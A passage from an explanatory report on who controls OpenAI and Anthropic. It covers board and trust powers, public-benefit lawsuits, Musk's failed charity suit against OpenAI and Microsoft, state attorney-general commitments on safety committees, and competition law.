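| OpenAI Foundation | 26 percent of OpenAI | Appoints and removes every director |
| Microsoft | Roughly 27 percent of OpenAI in October 2025 | No publicly known right to choose directors |
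| Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects four of Anthropic's seven directors |
| Company owned by Anthropic's founders | None through its special share | Casts 50.1 percent of the vote for the other three |
| Anthropic's ordinary shareholders | Their Class A shares | Cast the remaining 49.9 percent for those three |
| Amazon | 14.6 percent of Anthropic | None |
| Google | 13.4 percent of Anthropic | None |

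Google's holding is below its 15 percent cap, but Amazon's is above the 12 percent cap that Rijo found in the exhibits to Anthropic's October filing. Amazon's cap must therefore measure something other than its share of all outstanding stock, or apply only to shares acquired in certain ways. Neither cap currently affects control, because both companies hold non-voting Class N shares. Delaware law normally gives a class of shares its own vote on a charter amendment that would take away that class's rights, so Amazon and Google might be able to block such an amendment, but not a decision about a model.

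Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom, bought another $26 billion of Class N shares in a private sale alongside the public offering. Most of them already supplied Anthropic with chips or computing. They accepted shares without a vote, perhaps because they already had contracts with the company.

The founders' 50.1 percent comes from a single Class F share, held by a company that seven of them own. It lets them decide most shareholder votes and choose who fills the three board seats. Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, points out that any four of the seven can direct the vote. If no majority of the founders agrees, the share is voted the way the ordinary shareholders voted.

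Each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*), which gives the seven roughly a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. That would leave the seven with about 2 percent of the company, but they would still hold the majority vote. The Class F share disappears once the number of founders still at the company has been below three for 90 days.

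KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article, reports that after that, Anthropic also plans to divide its board into three groups of directors serving staggered three-year terms, so shareholders can replace only some of them in any one year. Unless someone has overruled the trust by then, it will be the most powerful single voter.

### How the trust can be overruled

The trust has five trustee seats, one of which was empty in November. The four trustees are the global health executive Neil "Buddy" Shah, the national security specialist Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and choose new trustees by majority vote. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust's arrangements prevent trustees from having a financial interest in the company.

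The trust's independence has limits. Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees. Trustees must also tell the board's nominating committee before they appoint anyone. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is on that committee, so she can object to a candidate before the appointment, though she may have no veto.

For years critics had a more basic complaint, that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust might have no real power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay from the AI Lab Watch project, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. It found no public proof that the trust could do anything the stockholders disliked. In Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, the law professor Jesse Fried said that, as of June 2026, a supermajority of investors could end the trust and remove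 the directors it had appointed.

The mechanism for dissolving the trust was not in Anthropic's charter. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, examined the September version of the charter and found only a procedure for converting the trust's special share into ordinary stock, which required the trust's consent. The post concluded that the power to dissolve the trust had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic published with its October filing.

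Mowshowitz read the filing to mean that the founders and employees, acting together, can overrule the trust. The employees would vote through their Class E shares. Rijo reports that they lose these shares if they go to work for a rival. If Mowshowitz's reading is right, the power to overrule the trust has largely moved from outside investors to the founders and employees. Amazon and Google cannot start the process or supply the missing votes.

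During the 2023 crisis, worried investors asked Anthropic whether the same thing could happen there. According to TIME, its general counsel, Brian Israel, said it could not. In one respect it now could, because the trust's four seats are a majority of the board, and a board can normally dismiss its chief executive. In early October 2026, however, one of those seats had been empty since May, so the three remaining trust directors could not have outvoted the other three. A tied motion to dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive, would have failed.

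If a full board did dismiss him, Anthropic's employees would have a legal way to overrule the trust, by voting with the founders. OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign to achieve the same outcome.

### Who may sue over the public benefit

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against the public benefit. Only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty. The plaintiffs must together own at least 2 percent of the company's shares or, if the company is listed on a stock market, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less.

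Anthropic's listing therefore changed who can sue. At its valuation of $965 billion in the summer of 2026, 2 percent of the company was worth about $19 billion. At the closing price of $88.91 on 20 November, a shareholder needs only about 22,500 shares, worth about $2 million, which many investment funds will own. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion in October 2025, judging by the value the companies put on Microsoft's stake, so its threshold was about $10 billion. Microsoft can meet that alone, but employees and small investors would have to combine their holdings.

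The threshold for suing depends on shares owned, not votes. Amazon and Google could therefore sue Anthropic's directors for neglecting the company's public benefit, or for sacrificing too much profit to it, even though they have no say in electing those directors.

Shareholders who sued the board over a delayed release would probably lose. Suppose Anthropic's board holds back a finished model for six months because of a safety concern, and the company loses $10 billion in sales. Under Delaware law, the directors have met their duty if they informed themselves, had no personal conflict of interest, and made a decision that a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve. A memo from the safety team and a record of the board's discussion might be enough to meet that test.

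The same rule would protect the directors if they released the model over the safety team's objections. They could point to the benefits for users, or argue that a rival would soon release something similar. A plaintiff would have to show that the decision was beyond reason, which is hard because reasonable people disagree about most decisions on AI risk. A director's Anthropic shares would not by themselves count as a conflict of interest, even though the release might raise their value.

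A claim that directors struck the wrong balance usually belongs to the company, so a shareholder must first ask the board to pursue it or show why asking would be pointless. Directors rarely have to pay damages personally for such a mistake, so the main remedy is a court order. They also owe no enforceable duty to the people the public benefit is supposed to help. Someone harmed by a model could sue under other laws, such as product liability, but not over how the board struck the balance.

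Plaintiffs also have little precedent or evidence to rely on. Delaware courts have decided few if any cases on this duty, and a Delaware PBC has to report to its shareholders on its public benefit only once every two years. Anthropic (2026) has promised a public report every year, and the first ends with a commentary by the trust, but the assessment in it is by the company. To find out why the board approved a particular model, a shareholder would have to demand internal records and might have to sue for them.

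Public benefit corporation (PBC) status protects directors who want to put safety first but does little to force other directors to do so. A large backer might still threaten to sue them to get access to documents or to embarrass the board. State attorneys general have other powers over OpenAI because its parent is a charity.

### Who decides to train, share, release or halt a model

At both companies, executives decide what to train, and the board supervises them. No backer is publicly known to have the right to order or veto a training run, although either company may have to postpone one if it is short of computing. Anthropic's trust cannot intervene directly. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus denies the trust any authority over daily management or strategy. The trust exerts influence mainly by choosing directors and giving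 advice.

The trust's directors might not want to stop a training run either. Mowshowitz describes the prospectus's core business plan as using AI to build better AI, with the warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Directors who accepted that account would see a halt as a threat to the company's survival, whoever had elected them.

**Sharing with a partner.** OpenAI has already largely settled by contract whether to share its models with Microsoft. Its directors cannot withhold a model that Microsoft's licence covers just because they have changed their minds. Anthropic has no publicly known licence this broad. Under its September charter, according to the LessWrong post, Anthropic had to tell the trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model to anyone else. The trust could not veto the transfer, but the directors it had elected would have had time to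 stop it.

Microsoft and OpenAI once had a joint committee, the Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review new models for serious risks before either company released them. In late 2022, Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine on users in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in 2024 that the test had used an early version of GPT-4 without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the test had involved GPT-4, but later confirmed that Bing had shown a small number of users results from an early version of the model.

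The Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey reported in 2025 that an OpenAI director learned of the missing approval from an employee rather than from management. They spoke in a corridor after a six-hour board meeting at which nobody had mentioned it. Hagey also reported that Altman had told the directors that the joint board had approved three contested additions to GPT-4. One director, Helen Toner, asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one of them.

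Both episodes are relevant to the board's later complaint about candour. The India test also showed that Microsoft could run a test without waiting for the joint board's approval, because it had the model, the servers and the users. The joint board is not publicly known to have imposed any penalty. The companies' published summaries of their 2025 and 2026 agreements do not mention the joint board, and it is unclear whether it still exists.

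At OpenAI, an internal group of specialists assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards, but Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The Foundation's safety committee can overrule that decision. It is less clear who has the final say at Anthropic. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement to refer release decisions to the board. The 2024 version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, gave the decision to the chief executive and one other officer.

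Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both apparently hold seats that the trust fills. If they objected to a model's release, they would need two more votes for a majority of a full board. The trust could replace its directors with people who shared its concerns, but this would take time, and the company might release the model first.

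Withdrawing a model already in use is harder than delaying one. OpenAI can remove a model from ChatGPT and its own API, but Microsoft may have a copy and a licence to run it. Unless the full contract contains a recall provision, Microsoft could keep offering the model in Copilot after OpenAI had decided it was unsafe. Microsoft would have strong practical reasons to follow OpenAI's lead, including its own liability if something went wrong, but the decision would be its own.

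Anthropic could probably withdraw a version of Claude everywhere, because the cloud providers that resell it are not known to have independent rights to the model. A longer halt to developing new models seems unlikely while competitors continue. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down alone and considers most such measures useful only if the whole industry adopts them.

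Ordinary shareholders cannot stop a model at either company. Only the chief executives can do so quickly. Directors can overrule them, and the Foundation and the trust can replace directors, but each step takes longer. Each also requires people outside management to find out about the problem in time, and in the Indian case they found out by accident.

### Whether money wears down mission structures

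Legal scholars disagree about whether a nonprofit parent or a trust can hold a company to its mission once it needs billions of dollars from investors. "Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance", a chapter of the Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence*, is pessimistic. It attributes Altman's reinstatement to Microsoft, a powerful "investor-supplier", and to a workforce that OpenAI could not replace. In the chapter's account, the episode suggests that OpenAI may already have drifted far from its original commitments despite its unusual structure. The chapter leaves open whether Anthropic will do better.

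Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, are also critical, but they blame the structure. Both developers raise money from profit-seeking investors, then let self-appointed "mission guardians" decide how much profit to give up. The guardians do not bear the cost of their decisions and are hard to remove, so they have little reason to compromise. Investors who cannot outvote them look for ways around them, and the mission may end up worse off than if there had been no guardians.

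Their main precedent is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it accepted a board of independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced they would not renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, several US states sold their Unilever investments, and Unilever's market value fell by more than $20 billion within months. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, which the directors had tried to prevent.

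Unilever could sell the Israeli rights without the directors, so it did not need to dismiss them. Microsoft did something similar in 2023 when it offered to employ OpenAI's staff. In both cases the guardians formally controlled the organisation but did not control an asset that mattered more. Both cases support Fried and Reiter's account of how investors respond, and they fit the Harvard Law Review's account equally well. The two accounts differ on the remedy, since one could conclude from the same facts that guardians should have less power or more.

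Fried told Gioino that OpenAI's directors had "achieved the exact opposite of their mission", because Altman stayed while the directors and researchers most concerned about safety left. That describes the outcome fairly, but blaming the board for it assumes that those people would have kept their influence if the board had never acted, and several might have left anyway. The dismissal was also a poor test of how a decision about safety would fare, because the directors complained about Altman's honesty, gave few details and did not ask OpenAI to delay or change a model. A board that had published evidence of a dangerous release might have kept more of the staff on its side.

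Trusts are meant to address a weakness of the PBC. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who worked on the trust, explains that PBC status *allows* directors to pursue the mission alongside profit. But shareholders in an ordinary PBC elect the directors and can replace any who take the mission too seriously. Anthropic gave people with no financial stake the power to elect most of its directors, so that directors would not have to please investors to keep their seats.

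The evidence favours the trust's defenders on that narrow point. Investors put more than $100 billion into Anthropic in November 2026 even though the trust elects most of the board and the founders control most other votes. The OpenAI Foundation also kept its power over every director through the 2025 restructuring. Aprill considers that outcome better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. If investors' money always weakened such structures, we would expect the companies' largest funding rounds to have removed these powers.

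But both companies raised this money during a boom, when investors were competing to fund them. Fried expects that if OpenAI's structure makes it hard to go public at a good price, it will ask the state attorneys general to loosen the terms. He also thinks it telling that Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati did not give guardians to the AI companies they founded after leaving OpenAI. They may have judged that guardians do not work, or wanted to keep control themselves.

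Neither the Foundation nor the trust is publicly known to have blocked a model. Executives may be avoiding decisions they expect the two bodies to reject, or the bodies may be approving whatever executives propose. Outsiders can't tell which from the public record. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. His view is supported by the fact that none of the four current trustees is known mainly for work on the risks of advanced AI.

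Fried and Reiter preferred Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's because they expected the investors' power to end the trust to make the trustees more careful. If the founders and employees now hold that power, the argument for Anthropic has changed, because the trustees have less to fear from investors but must keep the staff's confidence. Those employees own shares, as OpenAI's did in 2023. A long delay to a profitable model would cost many of them a large part of their savings, so they might vote much as investors would.

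## Suits over a charitable purpose: Musk against OpenAI and Microsoft

Only shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its public benefit. But OpenAI began as a charity, and the law lets other people sue over a charity's assets. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and donated about $38 million to it, argued that its leaders had taken the charity's assets for a private business and that Microsoft had helped them. He lost in May 2026 because he had sued too late. Nobody could bring such a claim against Anthropic, which has always been a for-profit company.

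### How a gift can bind a nonprofit

A donor can restrict how a nonprofit uses a gift more tightly than the nonprofit's founding purpose does. If someone gives a hospital $1 million for a children's ward, the hospital holds the money in what lawyers call a charitable trust and may not spend it on a car park. If the donor gives the same sum for the hospital's general work, the directors have much more freedom in how they spend it.

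State attorneys general are the main enforcers of charitable purposes, because the public that a charity serves is too large and vague a group to sue for itself. Donors usually can't sue unless they can show that their gift created a trust or that they kept some right to enforce the gift's terms. OpenAI (2025) asked the court to end Musk's case before trial, arguing that he lacked standing (the legal right to bring the claim) and that there was no charitable trust for him to enforce.

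Under California law, an investor that promised a donor nothing can still be liable if it knew the charity's leaders were breaking their promise to the donor and substantially helped them do it. Buying a stake in a nonprofit's subsidiary is not wrong in itself. But an investor that looks into the nonprofit's history before investing may learn things that a donor can later use to prove it knew about the breach.

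### What Musk had to prove

Musk had three claims left at trial. Chakraborty's *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits* lists the defendants to each. The requirements in the table are the usual ones in California.

| Claim | Defendants | What Musk had to prove | Cut-off date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | Altman, Brockman and the OpenAI Foundation | His gifts created a trust for a particular purpose, and the defendants used its assets for something else | 5 August 2021 |
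| Unjust enrichment | The same three and OpenAI's operating company | The defendants gained something that it would be unjust for them to keep | 5 August 2022 |
| Aiding and abetting a breach of charitable trust | Microsoft | A breach took place, and Microsoft knew of it and gave substantial help | 14 November 2021 |

The first two dates come from Local News Matters, which reported that the judge gave Musk three years to sue for breach of trust and two for unjust enrichment, counted back from the day he filed. The third comes from The American Bazaar and is later than the first because Musk added Microsoft to the case after he filed. In California, the time limit usually starts when the plaintiff has reason to suspect wrongdoing, even if he cannot yet prove it. If Musk had reason to suspect a breach before the cut-off date, his claim was too late.

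### From the donations to the trial

In 2015 Altman asked Musk by text message for $30 million over five years. Musk replied that they needed to discuss governance first, because he did not want to pay for something that later went wrong. Weeks later, Altman wrote that he planned a "pure play" nonprofit that would develop AI safely and distribute it "widely to humanity". Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) describes these messages, which were among Musk's main evidence that his gifts came with conditions. Musk resigned from the board in February 2018 but said he would keep paying the nonprofit's rent.

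Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024, then dropped that case. He filed a broader one in federal court on 5 August and later added Microsoft as a defendant. According to Local News Matters, the new complaint combined the charity claim with accusations of racketeering and violations of securities and competition law.

Before trial, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled twice on the strength of the charity claim without deciding whether a charitable trust existed. In March 2025 she refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* (2025) reports that she called the existence of a trust a "toss-up" and found the founders' emails "highly suggestive" but not enough to show that Musk would probably win. In January 2026 she refused to dismiss the claim and sent it to trial, although she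 considered the evidence unclear, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. This meant only that a reasonable jury could have decided either way on whether a trust existed.

The judge also postponed the competition claims when she set an early trial date, as Law360's *OpenAI And Musk Get 2026 Trial Date, Likely Sans Microsoft* reported. OpenAI meanwhile countersued, accusing Musk of a "years-long harassment campaign", and she allowed that claim to proceed, according to PYMNTS's *Judge Lets OpenAI’s Harassment Claims Against Musk Proceed*.

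Musk changed his case again just before the trial. He dropped his fraud claims, leaving two of his original 26 claims against the OpenAI defendants, and asked for any money to go to OpenAI's charity, according to Fortune (2026). Without the fraud claims, he no longer had to prove that Altman and Brockman had lied to him to get his donations. Ten days before the trial, Gonzalez Rogers criticised both sides for changing their positions and doubted that she had the authority to grant what Musk wanted, according to *'Constantly Shifting': Judge Rips Musk, OpenAI As Trial Nears* (Atkins, 2026).

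### The trial and the verdict

The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026 and lasted three weeks. A nine-person jury heard the case but could only advise the judge, Gonzalez Rogers, who would decide it herself. Legal experts quoted in Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al* (2026) described such juries as a "reality check" for judges in controversial cases. In her *Pretrial Order No 1 in Musk v. Altman* (2026), Gonzalez Rogers had decided that the jury would also consider whether Musk had filed each claim in time.

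Musk said he realised only in late 2022, around the time of Microsoft's $10 billion deal with OpenAI, that Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charity. He also argued that this deal, announced in January 2023, completed the breach, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

Musk's earlier statements counted against him. According to the legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, he had said in sworn testimony before the trial that he "started to suspect that he was being swindled" in 2017. On 24 September 2020, two days after Microsoft announced an exclusive licence to OpenAI's GPT-3 model, he wrote on Twitter that OpenAI seemed "essentially captured by Microsoft". That was more than ten months before the earliest cut-off date. Microsoft's lawyer, Russell Cohen, ended his closing argument by asking the jurors to remember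 the tweet, GeekWire reported.

Musk's argument about the 2023 deal was stronger than his account of what he knew. Courts sometimes treat a new breach as a separate wrong with its own time limit, and the 2023 deal was far larger than anything Microsoft had signed with OpenAI before September 2020. The jurors did not have to give reasons, but they probably saw the deal as a continuation of what Musk had complained about in his tweet.

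On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, the jurors unanimously found that both claims against the OpenAI defendants had been filed too late. Gonzalez Rogers accepted their findings as the court's own, Gold and Delouya reported for CNN. She said substantial evidence supported the finding and that she had been prepared to dismiss the case "on the spot".

Gonzalez Rogers, not the jury, dismissed the claim against Microsoft. Local News Matters explains that it failed because it depended on the charitable trust claim. The jury answered only two of the eight questions on its verdict form, which MLex's *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court* (2026) covered when it was filed. Chakraborty reports that both concerned the time limits on the claims against the OpenAI defendants. Jurors who answered yes to both were to skip the rest, including the questions about Microsoft.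 GeekWire nevertheless wrote that the jury had rejected the Microsoft claim as too late, and Microsoft welcomed the jury's decision to dismiss "these claims as untimely".

Reports also differ on how much Musk wanted. His damages expert estimated that Musk had contributed 50 to 75 percent of OpenAI's value and that OpenAI owed him up to $109.43 billion, nearly 2,900 times what he had donated. The expert also attributed up to about $25 billion in gains to Microsoft, which brought the total to the $134 billion that Fortune and GeekWire reported. WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* and Fortune (2026) later gave $150 billion, which does not match the expert's numbers. The $134 billion figure is therefore better, though it was the top of a range and the judge questioned the calculations. OpenAI told banks and investors that the case put at risk only the $38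 million Musk had donated.

Musk also asked the judge to remove Altman and Brockman from their jobs and to undo the October 2025 restructuring. These requests threatened OpenAI's backers more than his demand for money did, because the restructuring had created the shares that Microsoft and later investors held. Gonzalez Rogers was still hearing arguments about remedies when the jury returned its verdict, so she never ruled on whether she could grant these requests.

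### What the evidence showed about Microsoft

The trial produced sworn testimony and internal messages about Microsoft's part in OpenAI's history, but neither the jury nor the judge has decided what that evidence proves.

Musk's lawyers relied heavily on an email that Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote in March 2018, sixteen months before Microsoft first invested. Scott questioned whether OpenAI's donors knew about its commercial plans. He wrote that he could not imagine they had funded an open research effort so that its leaders could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back". Scott testified that he had written as a sceptic assessing a deal, and that he had been thinking of another donor, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. He later proposed the investment so that Microsoft could stay competitive, according to Law360. Cohen told the jury that the email showed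 only that Microsoft had taken time to get answers before it invested.

The email shows that a senior Microsoft executive saw the possible conflict with donors before the company invested any money. Musk needed to prove that Microsoft knew donors had restricted their gifts, which is more than suspecting that they might object. The answer Microsoft got when it asked would have mattered most. The email would help Microsoft if OpenAI told it that the donors had attached no conditions, but it would be strong evidence for Musk if Microsoft learned of conditions and invested anyway.

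Other testimony concerned Altman's dismissal in November 2023. Nadella denied demanding that OpenAI's board take Altman back but acknowledged offering to spend up to $29 billion, more than twice what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, to bring Altman and others to Microsoft. According to messages shown in court, he and other Microsoft executives had also given their views on who should sit on OpenAI's board, although Microsoft had no vote there.

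Musk's lawyers used this evidence to argue that OpenAI's leaders no longer served the charity. It is good evidence of Microsoft's influence but weaker evidence that Microsoft aided a breach of trust, because OpenAI had moved its main assets into the for-profit business years earlier. Microsoft also had billions of dollars at stake, which gave it an obvious reason to care who ran OpenAI, whether or not anyone had misused a charity's money. Nadella testified that Musk had never told him that Microsoft's investments broke any commitment.

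### Whether OpenAI betrayed its purpose

Musk argued that Altman and Brockman had moved the nonprofit's intellectual property and staff into a for-profit company in exchange for a stake in it, and that the deals with Microsoft left the nonprofit without meaningful resources. Brockman's stake in the company was worth $30 billion by the time of the trial. Musk's lawyers pointed out that Altman had more than $1.65 billion in companies that had signed large deals with OpenAI, such as Helion Energy and the chipmaker Cerebras.

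OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had attached no conditions to his gifts and that OpenAI had spent the money years before he sued. They also pointed to the nonprofit's stake in the company, worth roughly $200 billion, which made the nonprofit one of the richest charities in the world.

That stake is a good answer to the complaint that the charity lost money, but a weaker one to the complaint that its leaders abandoned its purpose. A museum that sold all its paintings for twice their value would be richer but would no longer do what its donors paid for. OpenAI could reply that its purpose was to ensure that AI benefits humanity, that this required billions of dollars, and that investors would not give such sums to a charity. Whether that reply was enough would have depended on how specific the promises to Musk had been, the question the judge had called a toss-up.

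The defendants also told the jury about Musk's own attempts to gain control of OpenAI. By 2017 the founders agreed that the nonprofit needed much more money, but they argued over whether Musk would have "unilateral control" of a for-profit company that could raise it. In early 2018 he proposed taking a majority stake in such a company or merging OpenAI into his car company, Tesla, and the other founders refused. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that Altman testified about Musk's attempts.

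This history makes it harder to believe that Musk donated on the condition that OpenAI never have a for-profit business, since he had been willing to run one. It also supports the defendants' claim that he sued out of resentment and to hold back a competitor. But it does not show whether the business OpenAI eventually built served its charitable purpose. That purpose exists for the public's benefit, so Musk could not have cancelled it by agreeing to a for-profit plan in 2017.

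The jury also did not decide the defence of unclean hands, which lets a court refuse to help a plaintiff who has behaved badly in the same matter. The defendants based it on Musk's attempts to hire OpenAI's staff for a rival business. With the jury out of the room, Gonzalez Rogers called the whole trial "a gigantic irony" because Musk was building a for-profit AI company himself. She kept most evidence about AI safety out of the trial, so even if the jury had reached the main claims, it would not have decided whether OpenAI was developing AI safely.

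### The appeal and the remaining claims

Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. No appeal is publicly known. He may have to wait, because a party can normally appeal only after the trial judge has entered final judgment on the whole case or a separate judgment on part of it.

Parts of the case were still open that summer, and on 1 July Gonzalez Rogers appointed R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge from Alabama, to mediate. *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (MLex, 2026) reports that he will mediate the competition claims, any counterclaims and everything else without a final judgment. That probably includes OpenAI's harassment claim. *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* (Swift and Wilts,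 2026) reports that Musk then won an order that could lead to a hearing of the competition claims.

Musk would find the charity verdict hard to overturn on appeal. The question of when he suspected wrongdoing is mainly factual, and appeals courts rarely set aside a trial court's findings of fact. His best chance would be a legal error, such as a mistake in the instructions about how the 2023 deal affected the time limit. Even if he won on that point, he would probably get another trial rather than a ruling that OpenAI had betrayed its purpose.

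### What the attorneys general obtained

Delaware and California had used their powers over OpenAI's charitable nonprofit before the trial. The nonprofit is a Delaware corporation headquartered in California, so both states' attorneys general could have sued to stop the October 2025 restructuring.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began her review in October 2024, when OpenAI still planned to free its business from the nonprofit's control. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits pressure from Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, with making OpenAI drop that plan. Jennings agreed not to object to the revised plan in return for a list of commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed with OpenAI, sets out similar terms, and Bonta told Fortune (2025)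 that his office would not oppose the revised plan in court.

The most important terms concern the Safety and Security Committee, a group of OpenAI Foundation directors. The committee can order OpenAI to reduce a model's risks and can halt a model's release, even when the company's own risk limits would allow the release. California also required a contract between the Foundation and the company that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over safety and security decisions. The committee's chairman, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

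Another term requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and to ignore shareholders' financial interests. If the board delayed a model for safety reasons and investors sued over $10 billion in lost sales, the directors could reply that the company's charter barred them from considering that loss. The campaign group Not For Private Gain, which had opposed the original restructuring, welcomed the requirement and called it foundational.

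How broadly the rule applies depends on what counts as a safety issue. Under California's terms, safety issues include every decision the committee makes in its official role. The committee may therefore be able to bring a commercial question under the rule by acting on it, for example by reviewing a plan to give a partner early access to a model. If the committee does not act, the company's board could treat the same question as ordinary business and consider profit.

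The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the business or create most new kinds of voting shares. An investor that wanted the right to vote for directors in return for its money would therefore generally have to persuade the Foundation as well as the company.

Critics doubted that the Foundation would use its powers. Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that its control was "illusory" because no one had seen it impose its values on the business. Both states tried to reduce the overlap between the two boards. Delaware required that at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, be off the company's board within a year. Christiano's appointment in September 2026 seems to have met that requirement a month before the deadline.

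### How the states could enforce the terms

California has the clearer route to court. Under the memorandum, the San Francisco Superior Court resolves disputes, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. The Foundation must also give the state 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or mission, a reduction in its power over the board, or a headquarters outside California. The notice gives the state's lawyers time to ask a judge to intervene, but it does not give California a veto. The lawyers can hire experts to review the plan and charge the Foundation the reasonable cost.

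Delaware's announcement mentions advance notice of major governance changes but no agreed court procedure. Attorney General Jennings could still sue under her general powers, because Delaware's attorney general represents the people a charity is meant to benefit. In OpenAI's case, her office described those people as "all of humanity".

If the safety committee ordered OpenAI to hold back a model and the company released it anyway, the Foundation could enforce its contract with the company or replace the directors. If the Foundation did nothing, California could ask the court to make the Foundation keep its side of the agreement. The state would have a strong case because the memorandum describes the committee's power plainly. An order would be less useful if Microsoft already had a copy of the model, since the committee's authority covers only OpenAI and the companies it controls.

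California would be in a much weaker position if the committee approved a model that the state's experts considered dangerous. The terms protect the committee's power to halt a release but do not oblige it to use that power. State lawyers would have to argue that the Foundation's directors had broken their duties to the charity, and a court would probably defer to the directors much as it would to a company's board. OpenAI does not have to notify either state before releasing a model, so the attorneys general might learn of a problem at the same time as the public. California can meet with OpenAI's senior managers at least every quarter, but the company can release a model between meetings.

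### States and private donors as enforcers

A state attorney general can avoid most of the obstacles that Musk faced. State law makes supervising charities part of the attorney general's job, so the attorney general does not have to show that a particular gift came with conditions. The attorney general can rely on the purpose in OpenAI's founding documents, which covers all the nonprofit's assets, including those Musk did not give.

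California's Government Code also gives the attorney general ten years to sue to enforce a charitable trust, compared with the three that Musk had. If the period runs from the event itself, California could sue until July 2029 over Microsoft's first investment and until January 2033 over the deal that Musk said completed the breach. Delaware's time limit is less simple, because its Court of Chancery usually considers whether a delay was unreasonable, and states can often avoid deadlines that apply to private parties.

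The jury's verdict does not prevent a state from suing, because neither attorney general was a party to the case and the jury did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its promises. Bonta's memorandum "reserves all rights and waives none". He agreed to it on condition that the information OpenAI gave him was accurate and complete, so he could reopen the matter if OpenAI had withheld something important. Otherwise, either state would find it awkward to sue over the restructuring, since both reviewed the plan for about a year and chose not to object.

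Donors have a different advantage because they can sue without anyone else's agreement. Bonta declined to join Musk's case in April 2025, but it went ahead. Without Musk's suit, the public would not have seen Scott's email or learned of Nadella's $29 billion offer, because the states conducted their reviews largely in private. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* concludes from the outcome that it is difficult to rely on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's duties. Few donors could afford such a case, and one who can may also be the nonprofit's competitor.

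The two attorneys general have mixed motives too. Both are elected, and Bonta's memorandum begins by describing the thousands of jobs OpenAI provides in California and the more than a billion dollars it contributes to the state's economy. The first commitment in the memorandum is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters in the state.

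## Competition law as a weapon and as a limit

Competition law applies to every developer and backer, whereas charity law applies to OpenAI only because it began as a nonprofit. Regulators, rivals and customers can all use competition law. In the US, where it is known as antitrust law, a private plaintiff who wins can usually collect three times its losses.

These partnerships raise two questions under competition law. One is whether a cloud provider that owns part of a developer and supplies its computing has enough influence over it for the law to treat the deal as a merger. The other is whether an exclusive contract between them shuts out rivals or raises prices.

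### When a minority stake counts as control

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal as a merger only if one business gains control of another or moves to a higher level of control. The law firm Macfarlanes lists three levels. The lowest, material influence, is the ability to influence a company's commercial policy, such as what it sells and to whom. An investor with *de facto* control decides that policy in practice without holding a majority of the votes, and an investor with legal control holds a majority.

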